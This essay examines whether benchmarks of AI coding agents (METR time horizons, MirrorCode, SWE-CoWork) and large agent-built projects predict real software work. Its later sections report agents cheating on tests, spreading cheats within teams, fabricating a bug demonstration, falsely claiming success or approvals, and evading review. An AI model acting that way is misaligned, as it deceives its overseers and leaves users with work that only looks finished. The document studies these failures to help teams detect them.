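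On 20 November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

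If a working week means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the constant-failure model gives an 80% horizon of about 13 hours, while a curve as shallow as GPT-5's would give about 7 hours. The same shallow curve gives 95% success on tasks that take a person an hour, or about two failures in forty. These tasks come with complete instructions, which the billing team's customers rarely supply.

A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) originally estimated that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or a little more than threefold a year. METR reports similar trends at 50% and 80% success. If the new rate continued and the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons stayed the same as GPT-5's, the 80% horizon would reach today's 50% horizon in about nine months.

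### How uncertain the horizons are

The choice of tasks affects both the horizons and the trend. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimate was 89 days when only models since 2024 were counted. A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is well within the range that such choices produce.

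Individual horizons are even less certain. The same change of tasks raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55%, to 214 minutes, with a 95% range from 117 to 480 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5's estimate was 320 minutes, with a range from just under 3 hours to just over 12. The two ranges mostly overlap, so they don't establish on their own that the models differ. However, the overlap somewhat overstates the doubt, because both models attempted the same tasks and much of the uncertainty is about which tasks METR happened to choose.

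The human times are another weak point. For its January set, METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. Timing people on week-long tasks is slow and expensive, so the longest tasks are the most likely to have estimated times.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates how much errors in the human completion times could change METR's results. If the times for all tasks were too high, or all too low, by the typical difference between two people, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raises horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all tasks equally shifts the horizons of old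 and new models by the same factor.

An error that grows with the length of the task would also distort the trend. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest professionals, those tasks would look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. On present evidence, the rapid growth is much better established than any particular horizon, but a team deciding which tasks to give a model this month needs to know the horizon.

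### Work that needs judgement

The November update also includes tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

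Models improve fastest where a computer can check the answer. In *reinforcement learning*, a developer has a model attempt a problem many times and adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. This works well for code and mathematics, where an automatic check takes seconds. It is much harder to use for choosing a research direction, because people may need months to find out whether the choice was good and may disagree even then.

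Whether any of the designs count as useful also depends on the standard. METR's researchers design such tests for a living, and they might reject many designs by capable people from outside the field. The result is still evidence that a time horizon of a working week on checkable tasks doesn't carry over to every kind of work. METR expects time horizons on different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, which could mean a week for one kind and minutes for another.

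Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap between test tasks and real work, using what OpenAI and Google had disclosed about their staff's use of AI. At 80% success, time horizons extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google.

These ratios are rough. The METR side of the comparison is based on general capability scores rather than direct measurements of the models. The company side covers whatever tasks the staff chose to hand over, and an experienced employee may do in two hours what takes a newcomer a day. These differences could explain part of the gap. Even so, a team that applied METR's figure directly to its own projects could expect far too much from a model.

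### Rebuilding a program without its source code

MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, includes tasks that would take a person much longer than a working week. An agent has to rebuild an entire existing program without seeing its *source code*, the text that programmers write and edit. The 25 target programs all work through typed commands and include tools for data, cryptography and biology.

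Epoch AI gives the agent the documentation, some example tests, and a copy of the original program that it can run but can't open. The agent has no internet access, so it has to work out the program's behavior from these. The new program passes a test only if it prints exactly what the original prints. The agent never sees about a third of the tests, so it can't just store the expected answers. Epoch AI scores the new program on a separate system that has no copy of the original, so a wrapper around the original would fail. When testers told an agent to cheat, it found no way to do so.

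In one task from Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees, in 14 hours at a cost of $251. Gotree has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it, though nobody timed a person doing it. Even the low end of that estimate is far longer than the time horizons METR was measuring at the time.

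The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only one that involves a rarely used command for changing dates. MirrorCode counts a task as solved only if every test passes, so even these versions count as failures. The bug would hardly matter to most gotree users, but in a billing program, a bug that affects only unusual dates is the kind that customers report.

A low score on a long task may only mean that the testers stopped the agent early to stay within a budget. Many coding benchmarks allow only $1 to $10 for each attempt, while one of the largest MirrorCode runs lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. A buyer should therefore check the budget before comparing scores.

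For the public leaderboard, each model has to rebuild the 15 medium and large programs in two programming languages, with three attempts at each version and up to seven days per attempt. The score is the share of attempts that pass every test. Epoch AI describes the benchmark as not fully solved. With only 15 programs, the standard error can be as high as 13 points, so the leaderboard can't show which of two models with similar scores is better.

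### Whether the models remembered the programs

The target programs are open source, so the models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs that a model had memorised them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did, which suggests that memorisation was not the main cause of their success.

This is good evidence that the agents did more than reproduce memorized code, but it doesn't rule out some help from memory. A screen can miss partial memories, such as the general plan of a program, and a good plan is a large part of the work. The memorized programs may also be the famous ones, which tend to be large and difficult, and that difficulty could hide any benefit from memory. Writing in Ada, a less common language that the leaderboard usually uses alongside Go, makes copying less useful, though a memorized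 plan would still help. Epoch AI expects the skill to carry over to code that wasn't in the models' training data, which would include the billing program.

### What an exact specification leaves out

A MirrorCode agent never has to decide what the program should do, because it can check any question against the original and get an immediate, consistent answer. An engineer adding a second country's tax rules has no such reference. Two colleagues may interpret a rule differently, and a third may know of an exception that nobody has written down.

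An exact copy also includes the original's mistakes. If the billing program were a MirrorCode target, an agent would have to reproduce the wrong total for 29 February to pass.

The tests compare only what the two programs print. They don't check whether another engineer could maintain the new code, and poor maintainability was one of the maintainers' complaints in METR's study of patches. A billing program also changes stored records and sends invoices, which the tests would miss.

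MirrorCode still tests more than translation, because the agent has to invent a structure for the whole program and keep it consistent over thousands of lines. A team replacing an old system while keeping its behaviour has a similar job, because it can check the new system against the old one, for example by running both on the same invoices and comparing the totals. For such projects, which include many rewrites of working software, MirrorCode is better evidence than a time horizon.

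### Finding out what colleagues want

SWE-CoWork, which Xinping Lei and colleagues published on 15 November 2026, tests whether an agent can discover requirements by asking, which MirrorCode does not test. The agent works in a simulated software company on 101 assignments, each in a different codebase. For each assignment, 26 simulated colleagues hold different pieces of information, some of which conflict.

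*Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the two best of the eleven models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of the tests for the requested changes but fully completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. With 101 assignments, a rate of 8% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 13%, so sample size does not explain the low completion rate.

The agents made mistakes at several stages. Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements the colleagues held, apparently because it sent too few questions. Agents also left out requirements they had been told about, and 31% of the requirements they reported as finished failed the tests.

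Unlike simulated colleagues, real ones might volunteer a forgotten requirement or take two days to reply. Real teams also rarely scatter the facts about one change among 26 people, so the 8% figure doesn't predict results for the billing team. The 31% figure is more worrying, because an agent in an ordinary company could just as easily claim that unfinished work is done.

### How success falls as requirements multiply

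A drop from 63% to under 8% can come from multiplication alone, as in the earlier example of a task with 20 requirements. If the agent meets each of k requirements independently with probability p, it meets all of them with probability p^k. When p is 63%, the probability of meeting all of them is 9.9% for five requirements and 6.3% for six. This calculation is only illustrative because the 63% is a share of tests, and one requirement may have several tests.

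The formula is the constant-failure model again, with requirements in place of minutes. It shows how high the success rate on each requirement has to be before an agent regularly finishes whole jobs:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | All 3 met | All 6 met | All 12 met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 79% | 49% | 24% | 6% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 28% |
| 96% | 88% | 78% | 61% |
| 99% | 97% | 94% | 89% |

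The payments company Stripe found a similar pattern when it tested agents on connecting software to its payment system. Faisal puts the average score at 78.1% and the share of runs that passed all the required checks at just 29.4%. An agent that passed each of five independent checks 78.1% of the time would pass all five 29.1% of the time.

An experiment in SWE-CoWork shows the limits of this arithmetic. Lei and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, the complete requirements at the start. The models' test scores rose by about 16 percentage points, but their completion rates didn't improve. A rise of that size would take GPT-6 Astra's test score from 63% to about 79%. With six independent requirements, that would raise its completion rate from 6% to 24%.

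The remaining failures therefore can't be both independent of one another and spread evenly over the requirements. One possibility is that most assignments contain at least one requirement that the agents nearly always fail, whatever they know. Help with the other requirements would then raise the test score without changing the completion rate. As with the patchy model, the billing team could use such an agent if the team could identify the difficult requirement and give it to an engineer.

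On MirrorCode, the independence assumption is wrong in the opposite direction. If gotree's 2,001 tests were independent, an agent would need a 99.97% chance of passing each one to have even odds of passing them all. But many of the tests rely on the same code, so they tend to pass or fail together. The constant-failure model also treats an early mistake as fatal. On MirrorCode, the agent can compare its program with the original and fix mismatches before submitting, so an early mistake often only makes the task take longer.

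The billing team could give its agent some of the same help with the tax project. An accountant could prepare a few hundred sample invoices for the second country with the correct tax on each, and the agent could check its work against them as it goes. The samples wouldn't help with questions the accountant hadn't thought of, such as what to do when a customer moves from one country to the other halfway through a billing period.

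## Judging a large finished project as evidence

MirrorCode tests agents by having them rebuild existing programs. During 2026, several companies had agents build or rebuild large programs outside any benchmark and published accounts of how the work went. The billing team might read one of these accounts and wonder whether an agent could move the team's program to a newer programming language.

Four of the projects are useful to compare. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun, a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, from Zig into Rust. Zig leaves programmers to manage much of the memory themselves, and mistakes had caused leaks and crashes in Bun. Rust's compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions for a processor, rejects many such mistakes. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes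 how GitHub moved the software behind its Copilot agent to Rust. The other two projects started from scratch. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had agents write a C compiler, which he describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026). Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool, had agents write a web browser and reported on it in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026).

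| Project | New code | Time | Bill for the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | About 1 million lines, replacing about 535,000 | 11 days | About $165,000 |
| Copilot agent software | More than 800,000 lines | About 14.5 weeks | About $120,000 |
| C compiler | About 100,000 lines | About 2 weeks | Just under $20,000 |
| Browser | More than 1 million lines | About a week | No dollar figure |

All four publishers sell the models or tools they used, so they had a reason to show the work at its best. Sumner discloses that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

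### What the agents could check their work against

Bun already had a large test suite, written in TypeScript instead of Zig, so the same tests could run on the new version. On Linux it has 60,624 tests, which make about 1.39 million checks. Sumner reports that the port skipped or deleted none of them, and he confirmed by hand that they were running. The agents also had the old code to translate file by file, so nobody had to decide what Bun should do.

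GitHub also had an old version of its Copilot runtime to copy, but it moved to the new one in steps. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) describes 128 separate changes, made with automated tests and human review while GitHub kept releasing new versions. During the move, the old and new parts ran together as one program.

Sumner rejected a gradual move because it needs temporary code to connect the old code to the new. Translating everything at once was reasonable for Bun because its tests covered so much. A team whose tests cover less would do better to move gradually, as GitHub did, because each step gets some real use before the next one and a new fault probably comes from a recent step.

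The C compiler had no old version to compare against, but the agents could use decades of public tests for C compilers and check their results against those of GCC, a long-established free compiler. When the new compiler failed to build a working copy of Linux, Carlini used GCC to find the faults. A script compiled a random selection of Linux's files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC. If the result worked, the fault lay outside the selection, and if it didn't, the next attempt used a smaller selection.

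Cursor's agents had published web standards to follow, but an outside developer's post, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, reported that the browser's code didn't even compile and that automatic builds of recent versions had been failing. Critics also noticed that the browser relied on existing libraries to read web pages, although Cursor's chief executive had described it as built from scratch. Cursor then repaired the build, and the developer Simon Willison got the browser to display legible pages with obvious glitches. The agents had made something that partly worked, but the million lines of code they wrote weren't evidence of that.

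### How much people steered

"One engineer in 11 days" is a fair description of the Bun port, but the engineer, Sumner, had created Bun and knew its code. He first spent about three hours working out translation rules with the model, then tried them on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest. He watched the agents for most of the 11 days.

When something went wrong, he usually changed the agents' instructions instead of fixing the code himself. About two minutes into the full translation, agents working in the same folder began shelving and discarding one another's changes, so he banned the commands that did this. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, the agents replaced failing functions with empty placeholders. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. A less attentive engineer could have ended up with a program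 that compiled but did very little.

Writing the first draft was a small part of the job. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN* dates the bulk drafting to 4 and 5 May, and Sumner merged the port on 14 May. In between, the agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests. At least two other agents reviewed each change solely to find faults, without seeing the reasoning of the agent that wrote it.

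Headlines attributed GitHub's Rust migration to one engineer and $120,000, as Jovanović notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026). According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, by the newsletter Engineer's Codex, that engineer drove most of the work but had a team supporting him. If all 800,000 lines arrived in the 128 changes, the average change was about 6,250 lines. Few people can read that much code closely, so the reviewers probably relied heavily on the tests.

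Carlini let his agents run largely unattended, but he put most of his own effort into the tests and the feedback the agents got from them. Someone who gave the same model a one-line request for a C compiler shouldn't expect the same result.

The savings are also hard to measure. Sumner thinks the port would have taken three engineers about a year. Such estimates are often too low, because colleagues keep adding features to the old version during the rewrite. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes how a nine-month rewrite can take 18 months or more. Sumner adds that nobody would have done the work by hand, so the realistic alternative was to keep fixing bugs in the Zig version.

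### Faults that the tests missed

By 8 July Sumner knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, and the team had fixed them all. The tests had passed before the merge, so they had missed these faults.

One bug came from a line that looks almost the same in Zig and Rust. In the Zig version, a check also added a file to a list. The agents translated it into a Rust check that exists only in the builds developers use for testing, so the released build didn't add the file, and a feature that updates web pages during development sometimes broke. In another case, an agent left a temporary value of 64 where the old program had used a much larger number. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

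The new version also fixes 128 bugs present in the last Zig version. Subtracting 19 from 128 would not measure the gain, because users had years to find faults in the old code and about two months to find them in the new. Some of the fixes also took further work after the port. Kelley, who created Zig, is unimpressed by the original engineering. He recalls in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* that Sumner, in his early days, took on problems he wasn't yet equipped to solve, with mediocre results. If the Zig code was weaker than it needed to be, careful work in Zig could have removed some of the same bugs.

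The best evidence that the port works is that people use it. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has run on the Rust version since 17 June, and according to Sumner hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison (2026) checked for the Rust version on his own computer and found the unreleased version number and the names of 563 Rust files inside the program. Claude Code probably uses only some of Bun's features, so other users may still find new bugs.

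The C compiler passed about 99% of the tests in most of the suites Carlini tried. But one of the first public complaints was that the example program in its instructions, which prints a greeting, failed on some computers because the compiler couldn't find standard files. Carlini disclosed bigger gaps. The compiler relies on GCC for one part of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produces run more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's speed improvements switched off. In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler software LLVM, compared it to a competent textbook compiler. He thought some of its design choices were aimed more at passing tests than at solving the general problem.

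### Why one success gives no success rate

A finished project shows that a model can do the job at least once, with that harness and that much help, even if it fails elsewhere. But to estimate how likely the next project is to succeed, the billing team needs to know how many attempts there were.

If a company attempts a large project with a model once and succeeds, the model's true success rate could be anywhere from 5% to 100% at the usual 95% confidence level, because a model that succeeds only 5% of the time would still produce that result once in 20. Selective publication weakens the evidence further, because readers see the successes but not the failures. If 20 companies each try a project with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

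Carlini's account is more useful than most because it describes earlier failures. He reports that earlier Claude models could barely produce a working compiler, and that Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any big real program. These failures don't show how often a model would succeed, but they show that the project was close to the limit of what models could do at the time.

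The four projects suggest what to ask about any other:

- How many attempts failed, including those with earlier models and those that people abandoned?
- Who intervened, how often, and how well did they know the code?
- Who wrote the tests, and did the tests exist before the agents started?
- Has anyone outside the company built the product and used it for real work, and what broke?

For the billing team, the answer about tests matters most. If its program has only a few hundred tests and half of its rules were never written down, moving it to another language could be harder than porting Bun, even though the program is far smaller.

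### Everyday work with the failures counted

Calculating a success rate requires the total number of attempts, which logs of ordinary work can provide. Microsoft reports that over ten months the Copilot agent proposed 878 changes to the core code of .NET, Microsoft's platform for building software, and that the team merged 535 of them, or 61%. The standard error is under 2 percentage points. This rate is a much better guide to everyday use than one spectacular project. But it isn't the rate at which the agent would succeed alone on any .NET task, because the team chose which jobs to hand over and some changes may have needed human corrections before they were merged.

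OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate was 46% in October, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of tasks that involved code for running finished models and serving them to users.

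In a September report with the same main title, OpenAI explains that an AI agent classified the outcome of each task. It counted only tasks for which it found evidence of what had happened. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so some details may have changed.

Leaving out uncertain cases can make the success rate look too high or too low. If a share u of the tasks is uncertain and the success rate among the rest is s, the rate for all tasks lies between s(1 − u) and s(1 − u) + u. With 20% of tasks uncertain, a reported rate of 46% is consistent with an overall rate anywhere from 37% to 57%. The classifier's mistakes mostly make differences between kinds of work look smaller. If it mislabeled 10% of successes and 10% of failures, recorded rates of 79% and 25% would correspond to true rates of about 86% and 19%.

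The growth since March may also reflect a change in what researchers delegate, as OpenAI itself warns. If half of the tasks were monitoring and half were serving code, the overall rate would be 52%. If monitoring grew to 80% of the tasks, the rate would rise to 68% with no improvement in the agents. OpenAI's September report did find a notable increase in the use of agents for monitoring.

Agents finished 25% of the serving-code tasks without intervention. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, writes that they failed the other 75%, but not all of those were failures, because the 25% excludes tasks that agents finished with help. In the six months before September's report, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An agent that needs one correction can still save most of a day's work if somebody notices when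 it needs correcting.

The spread from 25% to 79% is more useful to the billing team than the 46%. One company's researchers got very different results from the same agents on different kinds of work, so the team should log its own results by type of task.

### Examining a product too large to read

A person reading 200 lines of code an hour would need about 4,000 hours, or two working years, to read 800,000 lines. The team therefore has to learn about a product of that size mainly by running it.

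If an old version exists, the team can compare it with the new one on real work. The team could keep sending invoices from the old program while the new one calculates the same invoices in the background. A person would then examine each difference, since some, such as the 29 February total, would be the old program's mistakes. The comparison wouldn't reveal faults that both versions share.

Comparing real invoices covers only what customers happen to do that month. *Randomised testing*, also called fuzzing, uses a program to generate many varied inputs. If the program picks invoice dates at random, one date in 1,461 is a 29 February, so 50 invoices would have only a 3% chance of including one, while 10,000 would almost certainly include several. If the bug affects only tax-exempt customers invoiced on that date, and one customer in 50 is tax-exempt, the chance of hitting it in 10,000 invoices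 is only 13%. A better generator would choose odd dates and unusual customers more often than they occur in real life, and combine them.

The generator also needs a way to detect wrong results. Without an old program to compare with, it can check rules that must always hold, such as that a full refund restores the original balance.

If N random tests find no fault, the chance of failure on inputs of that kind is probably below 3/N, because a failure rate of 3/N would produce N clean results in a row only about 5% of the time. A million clean invoices thus suggest fewer than three failures per million. But this limit applies only to the kinds of invoice the generator makes. If the generator never creates a customer who moves abroad halfway through a month, the clean results give no information about that case.

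In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu argues that heavy testing of this sort is safer than human review, which can't keep up with the amount of code that agents write. He spent about a decade at Centaur, a small processor design company that had no code review by default and almost no hand-written tests. About 1,000 machines constantly generated and ran tests for roughly 20 designers and 20 test engineers, and the company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year.

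Centaur's record is good evidence that review isn't essential to high quality, but weaker evidence that an ordinary team can drop it, because half of Centaur's engineers were testing specialists. Luu thinks this is probably the biggest difference between Centaur and a typical software company. A processor also has a precise specification, while a billing program depends on rules that an accountant may know but never have written down. Luu replies that he has since tried the method on every kind of software that people said it wouldn't suit, and that it worked each time.

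Asking an agent to test its own work thoroughly is not an easy substitute. Luu had GPT-5.6 Sol write a program for Zstd, a data compression format, under 26 different instructions. One called for fuzzing, one called for writing tests before code, and one gave no advice. Luu ran each instruction 80 times at each of two effort settings and used hidden tests to check whether the programs worked. No technique did dramatically better than the rest, and the runs with no advice did well above average.

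The agents often used the named technique only superficially. When Luu told them to compare independent versions of the program, none of the 160 runs produced two complete versions. When they wrote something twice, they tended to repeat the same mistake. One task and one model aren't enough to show which technique is best, but the results suggest that telling an agent to "use fuzzing" is not enough. Luu reports that fuzzers written by models find real bugs within minutes in most projects, but miss basic cases unless someone who understands testing directs the model.

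Before the port, the Bun team was already fuzzing the functions that Bun offers to other programs. After the merge, it added fuzzers for Bun's parsers, the parts that read files and code. The new fuzzers have run the parsers 100 billion times and led to about 15 proposed fixes, so even a suite with more than a million checks had missed some problems.

The last check is a *staged release*, in which a few users get the new version first. Sumner merged the port before he was confident enough to release it, and then offered it as a preview. By the same arithmetic as before, a team needs about 3,000 invoices to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one in 1,000. Any staged release before 2028 would miss a fault that appears only on 29 February. A staged release also exposes some customers to mistakes. Because nobody can unsend an invoice, it should come after the comparison with the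 old program.

### Proofs that a machine can check

Unlike testing, a mathematical proof can cover every input. In a *proof assistant* such as Lean, the author writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. The author can be a model with a poor record, because the kernel applies the same rules no matter who or what wrote the proof.

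An accepted proof avoids the main weakness of a single finished project, because it is valid even if a thousand other attempts failed or people helped. The failures and the help matter only to someone who wants to predict whether the model will prove the next theorem.

A reader still has to trust the kernel, the assumptions and the theorem as stated. Lean can list the assumptions behind a proof, including any gap filled with a placeholder, but people have to judge whether the theorem expresses what they care about. Some agents in Luu's experiment had Verus, a tool that checks proofs about Rust code. One of their proofs was valid but gave no reason to believe that the program worked, because it assumed that three numbers were within a limit and then concluded the same thing.

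Compilers show how much a well-chosen theorem can improve software's reliability. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) compared different compilers' results on randomly generated C programs. The tests found more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning. The wrong-code errors found in CompCert were all in parts the proof didn't cover, and after these were fixed, about six years of computer time spent testing revealed no more.

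The billing team could ask an agent to prove that the total on every possible invoice equals the sum of its lines plus the tax due. Nobody would have to read the proof, which might be too long for anyone to read. An accountant would still need to read the definition of "tax due", because if it contains the wrong rate, the proof will still be valid but the program will charge the wrong tax on every invoice.

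## Checking that a reported success is real

Most graders are easier to fool than a proof checker, which rejects any bad proof. *Cheating* means passing a grader by exploiting a flaw or breaking the task's rules instead of doing the task. It raises the score on a benchmark, and in ordinary work it produces a change that looks finished. A good score and good-looking work can therefore both be misleading, even when they agree.

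Suppose the billing team's test creates an invoice dated 29 February 2024 and checks that the total is 118 euros. An agent can pass the test by adding a line that returns 118 for that invoice. The team closes the bug report, and the next customer with a 29 February invoice still gets the wrong total.

### Errors, cheats and false reports

Three different things can go wrong with the fix:

- In an *honest error*, the agent tries to correct the date calculation and gets it wrong.
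- In a *cheat*, it writes code that produces the answer the test expects without correcting the calculation.
- In a *false report*, it tells the team something untrue about its own work, such as that it ran all the tests when it ran two.

A good test usually catches an honest error. If the agent cheated by writing code just to pass the test, running the same test again won't reveal it. An agent can also hide either problem with a false report, but anyone who repeats the reported step will discover that the report is false.

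The team can judge whether code cheats without guessing what the model intended. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, counted code as cheating if it named particular test inputs, adjusted a value to satisfy a test against the rules, or changed the test file. A general formula that happened to fit the tests counted as honest. Misunderstanding is often a poor explanation for cheating, though. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models showed awareness that users didn't want this behaviour and disavowed it when asked.

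False reports also occur in everyday work. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, and severe evasion of monitoring or review in about 2%. Some agents claimed an approval that the reviewing agent had never given. If each of the billing team's 40 monthly reports had a 2% chance of severely misrepresenting the agent's work, at least one case would occur in 55% of months (1 − 0.98⁴⁰). The team's own rate could be quite different. One heavy user, writing in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), thinks such behaviour is probably more common on work that is very difficult or hard to check.

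### How METR counted the cheating

In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its time-horizon tasks. METR detected cheating more often than with any public model it had run in the same harness. In some runs, for example, the model obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers. METR (2026) calculated the result in three ways:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
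|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The top of the middle range is more than five years of full-time work. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model, so METR had little evidence of the task length at which the model's success rate falls to 50%.

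Ordinary pass rates also depend on how a team counts cheating. Suppose an agent honestly fixes 26 of the billing team's 40 reports, cheats on eight and fails on six. Its pass rate is 65% if the cheats count as failures, 81% if the team leaves them out, and 85% if they count as successes. A team deciding whether to rely on the agent should use 65%, because the agent produced only 26 working fixes.

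The 65% figure may understate the agent's capability, since the agent might have solved some of the eight honestly. But leaving those reports out assumes they were no harder than the rest. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites evidence that models that behave well on standard tasks may start cheating on harder versions.

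METR considered none of its three figures a robust measurement. It judged from the long-term trend and from other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's text before publication, though METR states that the review did not change its conclusions. METR and OpenAI agree that the model cheated. In its own report on the model, quoted by R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results."

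Even 11.3 hours could be too high, because METR can mark a cheat as a failure only if it detects it.

### A video of a bug that nobody had reproduced

In mid-2025 Dan Luu asked an OpenAI coding agent to find which change to a program had introduced a user interface bug, and gave it a range of dates to search. The agent first named a change made after that range, which was impossible, and then one or two more that were obviously wrong. Its next answer was plausible. Luu told the agent to prove or disprove it, and the agent replied that it had written a test confirming the answer.

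Luu then asked for a video of the bug in the normal test environment. The agent falsely claimed that it didn't have permission and offered to record one in a different browser set-up. The video showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu found it convincing, but something felt wrong, so he tried to reproduce the bug by hand with both versions of the program. He explains in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* that the agent had fabricated the whole demonstration by building an artificial environment to make the bug appear.

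Luu went on to use agents more heavily. He jokes that they do things that would get a person fired on the spot, and that he responds by starting a thousand more, but he is serious when he calls the experience great. At his company, he later built a system that turns customer-support requests into proposed fixes. People review every fix, and so far he knows of none for a bug that didn't exist. Although he doesn't make the argument himself, this work suggests that an agent that sometimes makes false claims can still save a lot of time if somebody checks them and the checks are quick.

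Benchmark scores for honesty may not predict how often a model invents explanations in real work. Luu found two benchmarks on which Anthropic's Opus models did much better than OpenAI's GPT models at detecting false information or not making things up. But when debugging real programs, he and the handful of people he asked found that Opus invented bad explanations more often than GPT. He suspects the benchmarks measure something different, but accepts that his sample is small.

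### How cheating spreads in a team of agents

Vaid's experiments, published in November 2026, tested whether agents copy one another's cheating. Each agent got a programming problem in which one visible test accepted only a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade code aimed at particular test inputs and required the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. When agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated.

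Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's code from the previous round. An automatic label marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The 94% is for Luna alone. In a later experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record for three models:

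| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw the test accept a cheat. That is a very good result, but 84 cases are too few to rule out that it fails to report up to about 3.5% of the time.

Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection against later ones. When an AI reviewer judged the code, it approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. The cheat was the only visible code that passed, so it may have shown them a method as well as suggesting that cheating was allowed. After a teammate's warning, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, but 82% did if it was marked as accepted.

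A single-agent test can therefore badly underestimate cheating in a team. Suppose each agent cheats 7% of the time in the first round, then 94% of the time if it sees an accepted cheat and 4% if it doesn't. In a team of four, each agent has three teammates, and the chance that at least one of them cheats in the first round is 1 − 0.93³, or 20%. The second-round cheating rate is then about 22%. In a team of sixteen it is about 64%, although someone who had tested only single agents would have expected 7% in both teams.

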